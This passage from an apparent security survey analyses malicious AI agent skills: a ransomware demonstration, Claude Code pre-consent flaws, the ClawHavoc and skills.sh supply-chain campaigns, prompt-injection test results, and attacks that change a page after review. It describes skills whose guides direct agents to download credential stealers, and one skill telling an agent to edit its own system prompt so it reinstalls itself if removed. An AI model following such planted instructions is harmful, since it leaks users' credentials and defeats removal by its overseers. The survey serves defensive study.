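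Chen and colleagues' structural analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a secret from one function to another, so the 3.1% probably leaves out some leaks.

### Checking what an agent does against what a skill declares

A complete log has the same limitation as a code analyser. If Cursor had recorded everything in Mitiga's test, the log would have shown the agent reading project files, running Git commands and uploading to GitHub, all of which coding agents also do for legitimate reasons. Li and colleagues argue that a monitor therefore needs a reference for what the particular skill should do, and the skill format does not provide one.

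They propose that each skill declare the files it will read and the network addresses it will contact. A testing skill might declare the project folder and no outside addresses. A monitor could then stop the upload without interpreting the instructions or guessing at anyone's motives. If a backup skill had declared only one folder of documents, the monitor could also stop it from opening the user's login keys.

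The declaration would have to be detailed to work. The postmark-mcp server contacted only Postmark, as a legitimate version would, so a list of network addresses would not have exposed it. A monitor would have had to compare each message's recipients with those the agent had specified. Snyk's advice to block the outsider's domain on the company's own network would not have stopped the copies either, because Postmark's servers delivered them. Similarly, if a skill has a legitimate reason to upload to GitHub, the declaration must name the repository, since an attacker's repository is on the same site as the user's. *PromptLogger* lists Telegram and the database service Supabase among the places where stolen conversations went, and plenty of legitimate software uses both.

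Environment variables would need their own entry. Li and colleagues note that reading one leaves no trace in a record of file access.

Even a detailed declaration would do little about credentials that scripts print, because the model has to receive the output of every script. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents remove recognisable credentials from the output before it reaches the model. That should work well for keys with a standard format, but an ordinary password can look like any other word.

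Declarations also have drawbacks. Authors would have to list access that they now leave unstated, and the specification would have to require every product to enforce the list. Products would have to either block or exempt existing skills, which have no such list, and an exemption would give attackers an obvious way to avoid the restrictions. Li and colleagues also warn that very detailed permission requests lead people to approve everything without reading, while broad ones restrict too little. A monitor must make its decisions while the agent is working, and each false alarm interrupts the user.

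A malicious author would also write the declaration and could ask for everything, so someone would still have to decide whether the request was reasonable. But a reviewer can tell fairly quickly that a testing skill has no reason to upload to a stranger's repository. That is much easier than working out everything that several hundred lines of instructions might lead an agent to do.

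## Excess privilege: a ransomware demonstration and two Claude Code flaws

A skill rarely needs privilege escalation in the classical sense of gaining higher permissions. Unless the agent confines the skill, its code runs with all the user's permissions, so it can already read, change or send away the user's documents.

The literature still uses the term "privilege escalation" but measures it against the skill's stated job, so Liu and colleagues group excessive requests with administrator commands and credential access. Stolen credentials can lead to escalation in the classical sense, because a login key may open a server on which the skill had no rights. An excessive request gains nothing by itself, so "excess privilege" would be a better name for it.

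The baseline is only as precise as the author's description. A skill for "managing your files" could justify almost any access.

### A GIF maker that ran ransomware

In the best-known demonstration of excess privilege, Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, added one short function to Anthropic's open-source skill for making animated GIFs. The function looked like a finishing step for the saved image, but it downloaded an external script and ran it. In a controlled test by Cato CTRL, the research team of the security company Cato Networks, the download led to real ransomware, MedusaLocker, encrypting the test machine's files. The demonstration involved no administrator rights or stolen passwords.

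Cherny used Claude's strictest mode, in which the user reviews and approves new code before it runs. After the user approved the skill, no further prompt or warning appeared. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude had also reviewed the skill's code, but it could not see the code that the skill would download later.

The download function was in the skill's files, so a careful reviewer could have objected to it without seeing the ransomware. Among the fourteen patterns, it matches external script fetching (SC2), a supply-chain risk. None of the privilege escalation patterns clearly applies, because encrypting a user's files requires only the user's own permissions.

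Cato CTRL reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025, about five weeks before publishing. Anthropic replied that skills are designed to run code and that users see a warning before running one. It added, "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." Cherny agrees that skills have to run code but objects to how far a single approval extends.

Anthropic's position is the usual one for downloaded software, since anyone who runs an installer lets it do whatever their account can do. Cherny even recommends treating skills as executables. But installers don't normally ask the user to approve individual steps. When an agent does, users have reason to expect it to ask about anything else that matters, and here it did not.

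Cherny also warns of multimillion-dollar losses, citing Anthropic's 300,000 business customers and an average cost of $5.08 million per ransomware incident. The test had no victims, and neither figure measures how likely a successful attack is.

### The consent gap

Cherny called this problem a consent gap, and Li and colleagues give the term a formal definition. Let A be the set of all actions open to the agent, including file operations, network calls and running other programs. Let D be the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and its optional header fields. The consent gap is then the set of actions granted but not declared:

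A \ D

The GIF skill's stated purpose is to make GIFs, which implies reading some images and writing a new one. The gap is everything else the agent can do on the machine, including encrypting the user's documents. Cherny's change altered neither the agent's access nor the skill's apparent purpose, so the harmless original had essentially the same gap as the ransomware version. The gap shows what a skill could do without the user's agreement, and it can be very large even when the skill is harmless.

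Li and colleagues add that the grant persists across sessions and covers every kind of action, including irreversible ones. It also survives later edits, because the user's trust is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its content. An attacker who takes over an author's account inherits the approvals users gave the legitimate version.

This describes the skill format more accurately than it describes some products. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent still asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, even if an installed skill calls for them. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule for that command. Anthropic says the rule normally applies to all future sessions in the same code repository. The lasting approval is therefore narrower than Li and colleagues suggest, but it is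 not limited to the skill that prompted it.

The definition is also hard to apply because D comes mostly from prose. Two people could easily disagree about whether "optimises images" covers sending them to an online compression service. The definition still suggests some remedies. A product can restrict A, require a complete D and enforce it, or ask the user again when a skill changes.

### Two flaws that acted before the user agreed

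Two flaws in Claude Code could allow damage before the user had answered the approval prompt, unlike the GIF skill, which did its damage after the user had given approval.

A code repository can include a settings file for Claude Code, so that everyone on a team uses the same configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can change that file. When a user starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether they trust it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point found that some project settings took effect before the user answered.

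CVE-2025-59536 involved MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running commands listed in the project. The project's settings could approve the project's own servers, so the commands ran immediately. The researchers used this first to open a calculator on top of the unanswered dialog, and then to take control of the test machine.

CVE-2026-21852 let a project redirect Claude Code's model requests to an attacker's address. Each request carried the user's API key, which identifies and bills the account, and the first requests went out before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project. With such a key, the researchers could read and change files that other developers had stored in the same online workspace.

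The severity scores, weakness types and version numbers below come from two entries in the US government's vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852*. Donenfeld and Vanunu give the dates and describe the fixes.

| | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect before consent | Ran commands from the project | Could send the API key to an attacker |
| Severity score | 8.7 out of 10 (High) | 5.3 out of 10 (Medium) |
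| Weakness type | CWE-94, code injection | CWE-522, insufficiently protected credentials |
| Reported to Anthropic | 3 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Fixed | 22 September 2025 | 28 December 2025 |
| First safe version | 1.0.111 | 2.0.65 |
| Change | MCP servers wait for approval | Requests to the model wait for the trust dialog |

GitHub, which assigned both scores, rated the two attacks as equally easy but scored the key theft lower because its effects are smaller. It also rated both as causing no harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one. But the stolen key opens a team's shared files, so 5.3 probably understates the risk to a company that stores work there. The flaw that lets an attacker run commands is still worse, since an attacker who controls the machine can usually take the key as well.

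No attack using either flaw was known when the CVE records appeared. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation as "none" in both MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852*. It assessed each flaw the day its record was published, before Check Point released the details in February 2026, so the assessments do not rule out later attacks on people who had not updated.

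### Why a patch closed one problem and not the other

Claude Code was supposed to show the trust dialog before running the project's commands or sending the agent's network requests, but it did not. Anthropic fixed both flaws by delaying these actions until after the dialog. Anthropic had no similar flaw to fix in the case of the GIF skill, because the product is meant to run an approved skill's code.

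The patches restored users' chance to refuse, but a user who trusts a hostile repository and approves its MCP servers can still end up running an attacker's commands.

An earlier flaw found by Donenfeld and Vanunu falls between the two cases. It involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. A project's hook ran only after the user had accepted the trust dialog, but the dialog's wording suggested that Claude Code would ask again before executing anything. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning. Two months later, it told Cherny that the existing warning about skills was enough. Both the hook and the skill cases involved a misleading impression of what would happen after the user agreed. The only apparent reason to treat the first as a flaw and the second as the user's responsibility is that people expect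 a skill to contain code but may not expect a settings file to.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* describes another case of premature execution, in which Claude Code could run a project's code before the trust dialog on machines with a recent version of the package manager Yarn. Fixing one such flaw does not prevent the next, because any feature that reads project files at startup can reintroduce the mistake. Ignoring dangerous project settings altogether is a stronger defence, and Claude Code now does this in some cases. According to Anthropic, a project's settings file can no longer start a session in the mode that skips permission checks or the one that leaves approvals to a second model.

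### A tool list that grants access

A skill's optional allowed-tools field only pre-approves the tools it lists, and the Agent Skills specification does not require agents to block the others. The field therefore does not reliably narrow the consent gap, although a user might expect a skill that lists only a file-reading tool to be unable to do anything else.

Products treat the field quite differently. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and from Docker, whose agent software can also run skills. For the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, it draws on Li and colleagues.

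| Product | What the field does |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lets the agent use the listed tools without asking until the user's next message, and leaves all other tools available under the usual rules |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Nothing, because the application built with the kit sets the permissions |
| Docker's agent software | Limits a skill to the listed tools if it runs as a separate sub-agent |

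The same list can therefore expand what a skill may do, restrict it or have no effect. Even in Claude Code, which applies the field, the list does not restrict the skill, and a longer list only reduces the number of permission prompts. In December 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified", citing this field among his examples.

Claude Code has a `disallowed-tools` field that removes tools, but it is not one of the six fields in the common specification. Anthropic's website rejects uploaded skills that contain any field outside those six. The author of a portable skill can therefore request extra permissions in the header but has no standard way to give any up.

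The allowed-tools field also bypasses the trust dialog. Anthropic warns that Claude Code applies this field from a repository's skills even during an automated run in a folder the user has never trusted, and that a skill can grant itself broad access this way. As in CVE-2025-59536, the project supplies its own approval, but Anthropic documents this behaviour as intended and advises users to read the lists first. Since version 2.1.282, an organisation can make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

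### Asking the user more often

Cherny recommends more detailed prompts for sensitive actions, but the evidence that permission prompts stop dangerous actions is poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high rate is natural when most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

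The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the true rate may be higher. Their lower stakes don't as easily explain the decline during a session, which suggests that adding prompts makes each one less effective. Users do seem to read some requests, though, because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention to one question about a whole plan than to fifty about single commands.

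Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The setting was also artificial, but the difference between the classifier and the testers is too large for that to account for all of it.

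The experiment's results are less applicable to a case like the GIF skill, because the testers saw a plainly dangerous command, whereas Cherny's user saw what looked like ordinary image processing. Paying closer attention does not help much when the prompt leaves out the harmful part. The study also did not measure how well the classifier handles skills that conceal what they do.

### Permission for each capability

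Phones ask separately for access to the camera, the microphone and the user's location. Agents can also ask for separate permissions, but their most useful tool, the command line, can reach nearly everything else. For example, denying an agent its web-browsing tool achieves little if it can still download a page with a shell command.

Claude Code lets users write rules that allow particular actions, forbid them or require the user's approval. A rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it. Claude Code enforces these rules itself instead of relying on the model, so a hostile instruction in a skill cannot persuade the agent to ignore them. But rules for shell commands work by matching text, and a differently written command can run the same program without matching the rule. Anthropic therefore advises against treating shell command rules as a security boundary and recommends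 a sandbox for limits that must hold.

Users also weaken the rules. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Some users had approved every command that runs Python, which is almost the same as approving everything. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, so those commands go to the classifier.

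Permissions would be more useful if they specified files and network addresses instead of tools, as Li and colleagues propose for skill declarations. Claude Code has moved some way towards this for network access. When a command runs in its sandbox under auto mode, Claude lists the addresses the command needs, the classifier reviews them, and the sandbox allows that command to reach only the approved ones. Because Claude writes the list at the time of use, the list doesn't help a user decide whether to install a skill, but it also doesn't depend on the skill author's honesty.

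### Sandboxes

A sandbox reduces A, the set of possible actions, regardless of what the skill declares or what the user clicks. The operating system enforces the limits, so nobody has to judge what a command is for. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access, because an agent with open network access can leak any file it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can escape the network limits.

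A network limit on the GIF skill would have stopped the download unless the attacker's server was on the approved list. A file limit would have confined any encryption to the folders the skill could write to. Those folders might still have included the user's current project, so a sandbox would have reduced the damage but not necessarily prevented it.

Incomplete coverage is a more practical weakness. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not everything else that runs in a session. It also does not work natively on Windows, where users need a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine. Li and colleagues point out that without a complete declaration from the skill's author, neither a user nor an auditing tool can determine whether a sandbox is strict enough for a particular skill.

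### What agents enforced by late 2026

By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default on every plan. Automated runs started in Manual mode unless another mode was set, and Claude Code refused any action that needed approval but had not received it. The sandbox remained a separate setting. The usual protection was therefore a model's judgment about each action, and firm limits applied only for users who configured them. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises people to keep reviewing sensitive operations.

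OpenAI's Codex had a comparable mode called Auto-review and a less restricted one called Full Access. Anthropic commissioned the research company Trajectory Labs to test both agents in July 2026 on 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time under Full Access and 5.83% under Auto-review. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

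Automated review clearly helped Codex, but it can explain little of Claude Code's result, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off. The tests covered only indirect injection, so the results may not apply to instructions written into a skill itself. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the comparison may no longer hold.

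## Supply-chain campaigns: ClawHavoc and the July 2026 skills.sh campaign

Permission checks apply only after a user installs an extension. Two campaigns in 2026 succeeded at an earlier step by getting malicious skills into marketplaces under names people already trusted. ClawHavoc put hundreds of them on ClawHub within a few days. The July campaign used copies of a popular tool's skills on skills.sh to steal developers' credentials.

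### ClawHavoc

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, and nobody reviewed them for security. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

Koi (2026) exposed the campaign on 1 February. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had an OpenClaw agent examine all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and checked its findings himself. They identified 341 malicious skills. Of these, 335 used nearly identical tactics, so Koi attributed them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

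The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. About a third of the skills promised help with cryptocurrency, and others claimed to summarise YouTube videos, connect to Google's office software or keep the user's tools up to date. Another 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line tool, some with a single letter doubled. Many names were an ordinary phrase followed by a few random characters, which let the attackers publish dozens of listings for the same purpose.

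The documentation looked professional and, according to Antiy, ran to 500–700 lines. In a section on prerequisites, the attackers told readers to install a helper program, which was malware. The Windows version could record keystrokes and capture credentials. The Mac version was Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, login keys, Telegram chats, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The campaign is closest to external script fetching (SC2) among the fourteen patterns.

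This did not require a flaw in OpenClaw, or even an agent. Antiy describes it as a trick on the person reading the instructions. It suspects that technically skilled users were especially exposed because they are used to long setup procedures for AI tools, whereas a novice might not manage to open a command window. Snyk describes the instructions as directed at the agent. Both accounts are plausible, since the user and the agent can read the same file.

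The six skills outside the main campaign worked differently. Two actually searched a prediction market but also opened a back door during normal use. Three required a fake sign-in tool. The last, a supposed weather assistant, stole OpenClaw's configuration file, which can contain keys for paid AI services.

### Why the counts differ

Security companies published very different counts of malicious ClawHub skills within about two weeks. Snyk (2026) confirmed 76 in an audit of 3,984 skills, while Antiy counted 1,184.

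| Count | Date | Malicious | Collection searched | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 skills | Skills listed at the time of the audit |
| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | ClawHub's history | Packages from twelve accounts, including removed ones |
| Snyk | 5 February | 76 | 3,984 skills | Skills that a person confirmed as malicious |
| Koi, update | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 skills | Koi's findings to date |

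Antiy's total is larger than Koi's mainly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Koi's total was still only 824 eleven days later, so Antiy's figure is not a later stage of the same count. It also doesn't measure ClawHavoc as Koi defined it, because Antiy's examples include the weather assistant and one of the back-door skills, which Koi kept separate. Antiy says the links between the twelve accounts need further analysis. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, so the number of distinct attacks is far lower than the total.

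A rate calculated from Antiy's figures would be misleading, because most of the malicious packages were no longer among the 3,498 skills on ClawHub when Antiy published. By Koi's figures, 11.9% of skills were malicious in the first audit and about 7.7% two weeks later. The percentage fell because the marketplace nearly quadrupled in size while the number of malicious skills only more than doubled.

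Snyk's low figure partly reflects a stricter standard. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned a downloaded copy of ClawHub and confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They counted each combination of author and skill name once, however many versions it had, and they call 76 an undercount. Their scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, so some of the other 458 may also have been malicious.

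Snyk's copy may also have lacked much of ClawHavoc. Snyk advised users to remove anything by four named accounts, but these did not include hightower6eu, the source of 57% of the packages Antiy counted. Antiy's count is incomplete too, because its list of twelve accounts omits one of Snyk's four.

Of the skills Snyk examined, 1,467 (36.8%) had at least one security flaw, and its scanners found prompt injection in 2.6%. The headline of Snyk's announcement wrongly refers to 1,467 malicious payloads and to prompt injection in 36% of skills.

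### The July campaign on skills.sh

The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh, which lists skills from GitHub repositories. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces how one attacker exploited skills.sh. On 2 July, the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name very similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's source code and skills. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were harmless at first.

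On 11 July, the attacker added malicious instructions to a setup guide that the skills told agents to consult when Paperclip needed installing. An agent that followed the guide downloaded and ran a program that searched the machine for credentials and sent them to the attacker. The guide called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package.

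The program checked more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud and database credentials, and the settings of AI coding tools. It also looked for tokens for npm and for PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. A thief could use such a token to publish malware under the victim's name. Zenity Labs concludes that the program targeted developers' computers, agents' workspaces and the servers that automatically build and test software.

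Zenity Labs noticed the skills on 1 August, when they were still on the site's trending list. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within twelve hours of being told, but the malicious instructions had by then been available for three weeks.

The removal did not reach copies elsewhere. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may survive in other repositories, on sites that collect skills and on users' machines, but doesn't estimate how many copies remain. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users have to delete installed copies themselves. Zenity (2026) also found dozens of other malicious skills, including one that told the agent to change its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone removed it.

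ClawHub had similar trouble after ClawHavoc. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake version of the marketplace's command-line tool that disappeared on 3 February, while a variant with a slightly different name stayed up and was installed nearly 100 times. On 5 February, Antiy found that 60 malicious packages from one account were still available.

### What 1.7 million installations can mean

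By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for the fake Paperclip skills. One person or automated system can add to this total many times, as with the downloads of postmark-mcp, so it does not measure the number of users or victims.

Installing several skills together also inflates the total. On 11 July, the trending list showed about 7,800 installations for the leading fake skill and 46,600 for all six, an average of nearly 7,800 each. Such similar counts suggest that most people or automated systems installed the whole set at once. Individual counters later approached 300,000, so the 1.7 million may represent only about 300,000 installations of the set.

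Some of those installations happened before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Even after that date, installing a skill did not necessarily run the malware, because the agent might never have needed the setup guide. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and investigating if someone only installed the skills.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can also easily inflate download counts, and say that some malicious skills had high counts before their removal. One fake Paperclip skill showed 2,264 installations on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the organisation. Automated installations could explain that many for an unknown copy, though Zenity Labs' account does not prove it. The 14,285 downloads that Antiy recorded for the 60 packages still on ClawHub, an average of 238 each, may also be inflated.

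A falsely high count can still do harm because it moves a skill up the trending list, where real users see it and may take its apparent popularity as a recommendation.

### Comparison with npm and PyPI

The attacker behind the Paperclip copies also put two malicious packages on PyPI, containing variants of the same credential stealer. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. Detection took longer on skills.sh, but it was also harder there, because the skills contained only instructions for fetching the malware, while the packages contained the malware itself, which a code scanner can recognise. Detection did not immediately end distribution on PyPI either, since the registry recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July.

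ClawHavoc imitated names much as attackers on package registries have long done. Dependencies are another shared weakness. In July 2026, someone republished four npm packages belonging to AsyncAPI, a family of developer tools, with malware inside. Microsoft (2026) reports that many other tools relied on one of the four, so the malware could reach developers and build servers that had not installed that package directly. Several of the fake Paperclip skills did something loosely similar by sending the agent to another skill, which led to the malicious guide. A program that lists a project's dependencies would probably miss this chain because it consisted of ordinary sentences.

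Skill authors are also exposed to account takeover, because skills.sh draws on GitHub. OpenSourceMalware describes a campaign that took over accounts to compromise hundreds of Python repositories on GitHub.

Snyk exaggerates the difference between skills and traditional packages when it argues that skills are more dangerous and that packages run "in isolated contexts". An npm package can run a script during installation, normally with all the user's permissions, so neither broad access nor automatic execution is new. With skills, however, a written sentence can now have the same effect. An agent that needs a missing program may read the instructions, download the program and run it without the user seeing the setup guide.

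Snyk also reports that 91% of the skills it confirmed as malicious combined malicious code with prompt injection. Its definition of injection includes any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, and in a sample scan it applied the label to a disguised installation command of the ClawHavoc type. Some of these instructions could equally have been meant for people, so the 91% figure does not establish how many attackers were trying to manipulate a model.

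Neither npm nor PyPI can recall a package from the machines that already have it, as the postmark-mcp case showed, but finding those machines is easier. Both malicious PyPI packages received numbered entries in OSV, a public database that security tools can check against a project's list of packages. Skills are harder to trace because they are folders that people copy, rename and edit, often without any such list. Koi released Clawdex, itself a skill, to check installed OpenClaw skills against Koi's own database. In later scans, Koi found malicious skills posing as security scanners, so a worried user could easily have installed one of those instead.

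### What the marketplaces changed

ClawHub's maintainers removed many malicious skills by hand in early February. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a reporting function that automatically hides a skill once three different users report it. Antiy called this necessary but far from sufficient, and recommended automated analysis backed by a dedicated response team. User reports help only after someone has noticed a problem, and three hostile accounts could presumably hide a legitimate skill.

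Trail of Bits reports that OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal to scan skills on ClawHub, and that skills.sh added scanners from the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic began scanning the add-ons in its own marketplace for malicious code in August, but only for customers on Enterprise plans, which require at least 20 seats. Smaller companies can use the same marketplace, but they don't get the scanning.

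Scanning does not establish who published a skill. Identity checks like those for OpenAI's plugin directory would make it harder for one person to open a dozen disposable accounts. Snyk had criticised ClawHub for lacking code signing, in which a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has altered the files. A signature would help users tell the real Paperclip skills from a copy if they knew which signature to expect. It would not show that the signer was honest, and an attacker who stole the signing key along with the account could sign malware.

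### Malicious skills in late 2026

The TrojanPony campaign showed that malicious skills can pass security scanners. From July, an attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents, which worked like the originals but installed a Windows program that steals credentials. The security company AIR reported the campaign on 26 November. Three days later, one of the copies was still on skills.sh and had passed all three of the site's scanners, according to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

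By then, GitHub no longer had the attacker's original account, but AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware. Only 20 of these were legitimate repositories that the attacker had hijacked, according to the breakdown in IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report whose headline says that over 480 repositories had fallen to the attack. Of the rest, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills, 51 were connected with a fake version of a computer game, and three were fraudulent desktop applications. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains that all 20 hijacked repositories belonged to one developer whose GitHub token the attacker had stolen.

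Popularity was again a poor indicator of safety. Five of the malicious repositories had a combined 2,482 GitHub stars, and the researchers suspect that the attacker inflated the number. ThreatRoundup reports that 50 automated accounts had copied the fake game, and these copies make up nearly all the repositories in that group.

Malicious skills therefore remained available in late November, but it is less clear how many new ones attackers were still uploading. By then, the TrojanPony attacker had turned mainly to desktop applications, the fake game and the hijacked repositories. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its total on 10 November, but some of those skills could date from much earlier in the year.

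The best indication of scale comes from the security company ESET's data for the first half of 2026. ESET examined about 900,000 skills and classed more than 3,000, or roughly one in 300, as directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). This rate is far below the 11.9% Koi found on ClawHub at the height of the first campaign, but the two figures cover different collections, so the difference does not show that the marketplaces' new checks were working.

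## Extensions whose content changes after review

A review covers only what an extension contained at the time. The agent may load something different a month later, sometimes even though nobody has edited the extension. The fake Paperclip skills did nothing harmful for most of their first week on skills.sh, so a reviewer who approved them then would not have made a mistake.

Software engineers call this problem a gap between time of check and time of use (CWE-367). In the textbook case, a program with high privileges checks that a user may write to a certain file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes that name lead to a protected file, which the program overwrites even though it checked a different one. Programmers usually fix this by opening the file once, then checking and writing to that open file, so that changing where the name leads has no effect.

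An extension has the same flaw whenever a reviewer checks what a package name or web address points to and the agent later looks it up again. In the textbook case, the attacker must act within perhaps a few milliseconds, but the owner of a package or web page can wait months, until many people have installed the skill.

### A package that turns harmful later

SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* gives the example of a skill that formats code. The skill's instructions direct the agent to run a Python script, and comments at the top of the script list the packages it needs, without version numbers. A tool called uv reads the list, downloads the latest version of each package and runs the script. The script and its packages are harmless during review. An attacker who controls one of the packages can later publish a malicious version, which uv will download when agents use the skill, even though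 the skill's own files haven't changed.

SafeDep constructed this scenario as an illustration, so it has no victims. It needs little experimental proof because uv is working as designed, and SafeDep stresses that neither uv nor the comment format has a vulnerability. Like traditional supply-chain attacks, this one requires the malicious code to exist when someone installs the package, so SafeDep is less convincing when it cites that requirement as a contrast. The difference is that installation can happen again, unobserved, during ordinary use of the skill, instead of once when a developer sets up a project.

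This is an unpinned dependency (SC1), one of the fourteen patterns, which Liu and colleagues rate Low. The rating makes sense when a careless author relies on someone else's legitimate package. In SafeDep's example, the author leaves the version open on purpose, but the skill's files look the same in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer would at least have to find out who publishes the package.

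Pinning the package to an exact version would have stopped the attack. It would also have protected users of postmark-mcp who pinned a version earlier than 1.0.16, the release in which the email server began copying messages. But the author of a malicious skill won't pin packages voluntarily, so the marketplace or the agent has to require it. The package's own dependencies must be pinned too. A lock file does this by recording the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. It usually also records a hash of each one, a checksum that in practice changes whenever the contents do.

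### A page that changed after the scan

In June 2026, AIR, which later reported the TrojanPony campaign, tested a similar attack on real users, using a web page instead of a package. Its researchers wrote a skill for designing a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill directed the agent to a documentation page for help installing Stitch's software. AIR owned the page's web address, which at first led to the genuine documentation.

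The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. The researchers submitted it to a GitHub marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, and it was accepted after a few days. Anyone who looked up the skill then saw the whole repository's star count. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. It tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones skills.sh uses, and all of them marked it safe.

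Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The new version contained instructions to download and run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. From these messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

The scanners were right about the files they received, which contained no malicious code. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) points out that an honest author might have written nearly the same instructions, since the software was new and its documentation was likely to change. Only the address was wrong. Hoppe thinks a reader who did not already know where Google hosts Stitch had no chance of noticing, but a reviewer could have looked up the official address in a minute or so. The fault was visible from the first day, although a reviewer had to distrust an ordinary link to find it. If an attacker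 had taken over Google's own page instead, checking the address would not have helped.

AIR's method is better established than its results. Hoppe found the submission, the review and the skill file on GitHub, and the file was still there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its account. The Hacker News reports that other researchers have independently demonstrated the scanners' blind spot for outside links. But AIR is the only source for the 26,000 agents, the corporate accounts and the claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. Its wording has also become stronger. AIR's researchers write in *Plugin4Shell*, an account of a later flaw, that they "seized control" of over 26,000 agents, although the script had only collected email addresses.

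AIR has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers, and at the time of the experiment it was preparing to launch its own marketplace. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports the company's funding.

According to a count attributed to AIR, 17,822 of 142,836 skills, or about one in eight, rely on outside sources for instructions. This suggests how many other skills someone could change in the same way, not how many are malicious, since most of those sources are presumably the manuals of honest projects. The figure also depends on what counts as relying on a source. A skill that lists a manual as further reading is much less exposed than one that requires the agent to follow the manual before doing anything else. An outsider would need AIR's definition and its list of skills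 to check the figure.

### Why a hash of the skill does not cover the page

A marketplace could calculate a hash of a skill's files when it reviews them, and the agent could check the files against that hash before every use. This would detect any later edit to SKILL.md or the scripts, but it would not have detected AIR's change.

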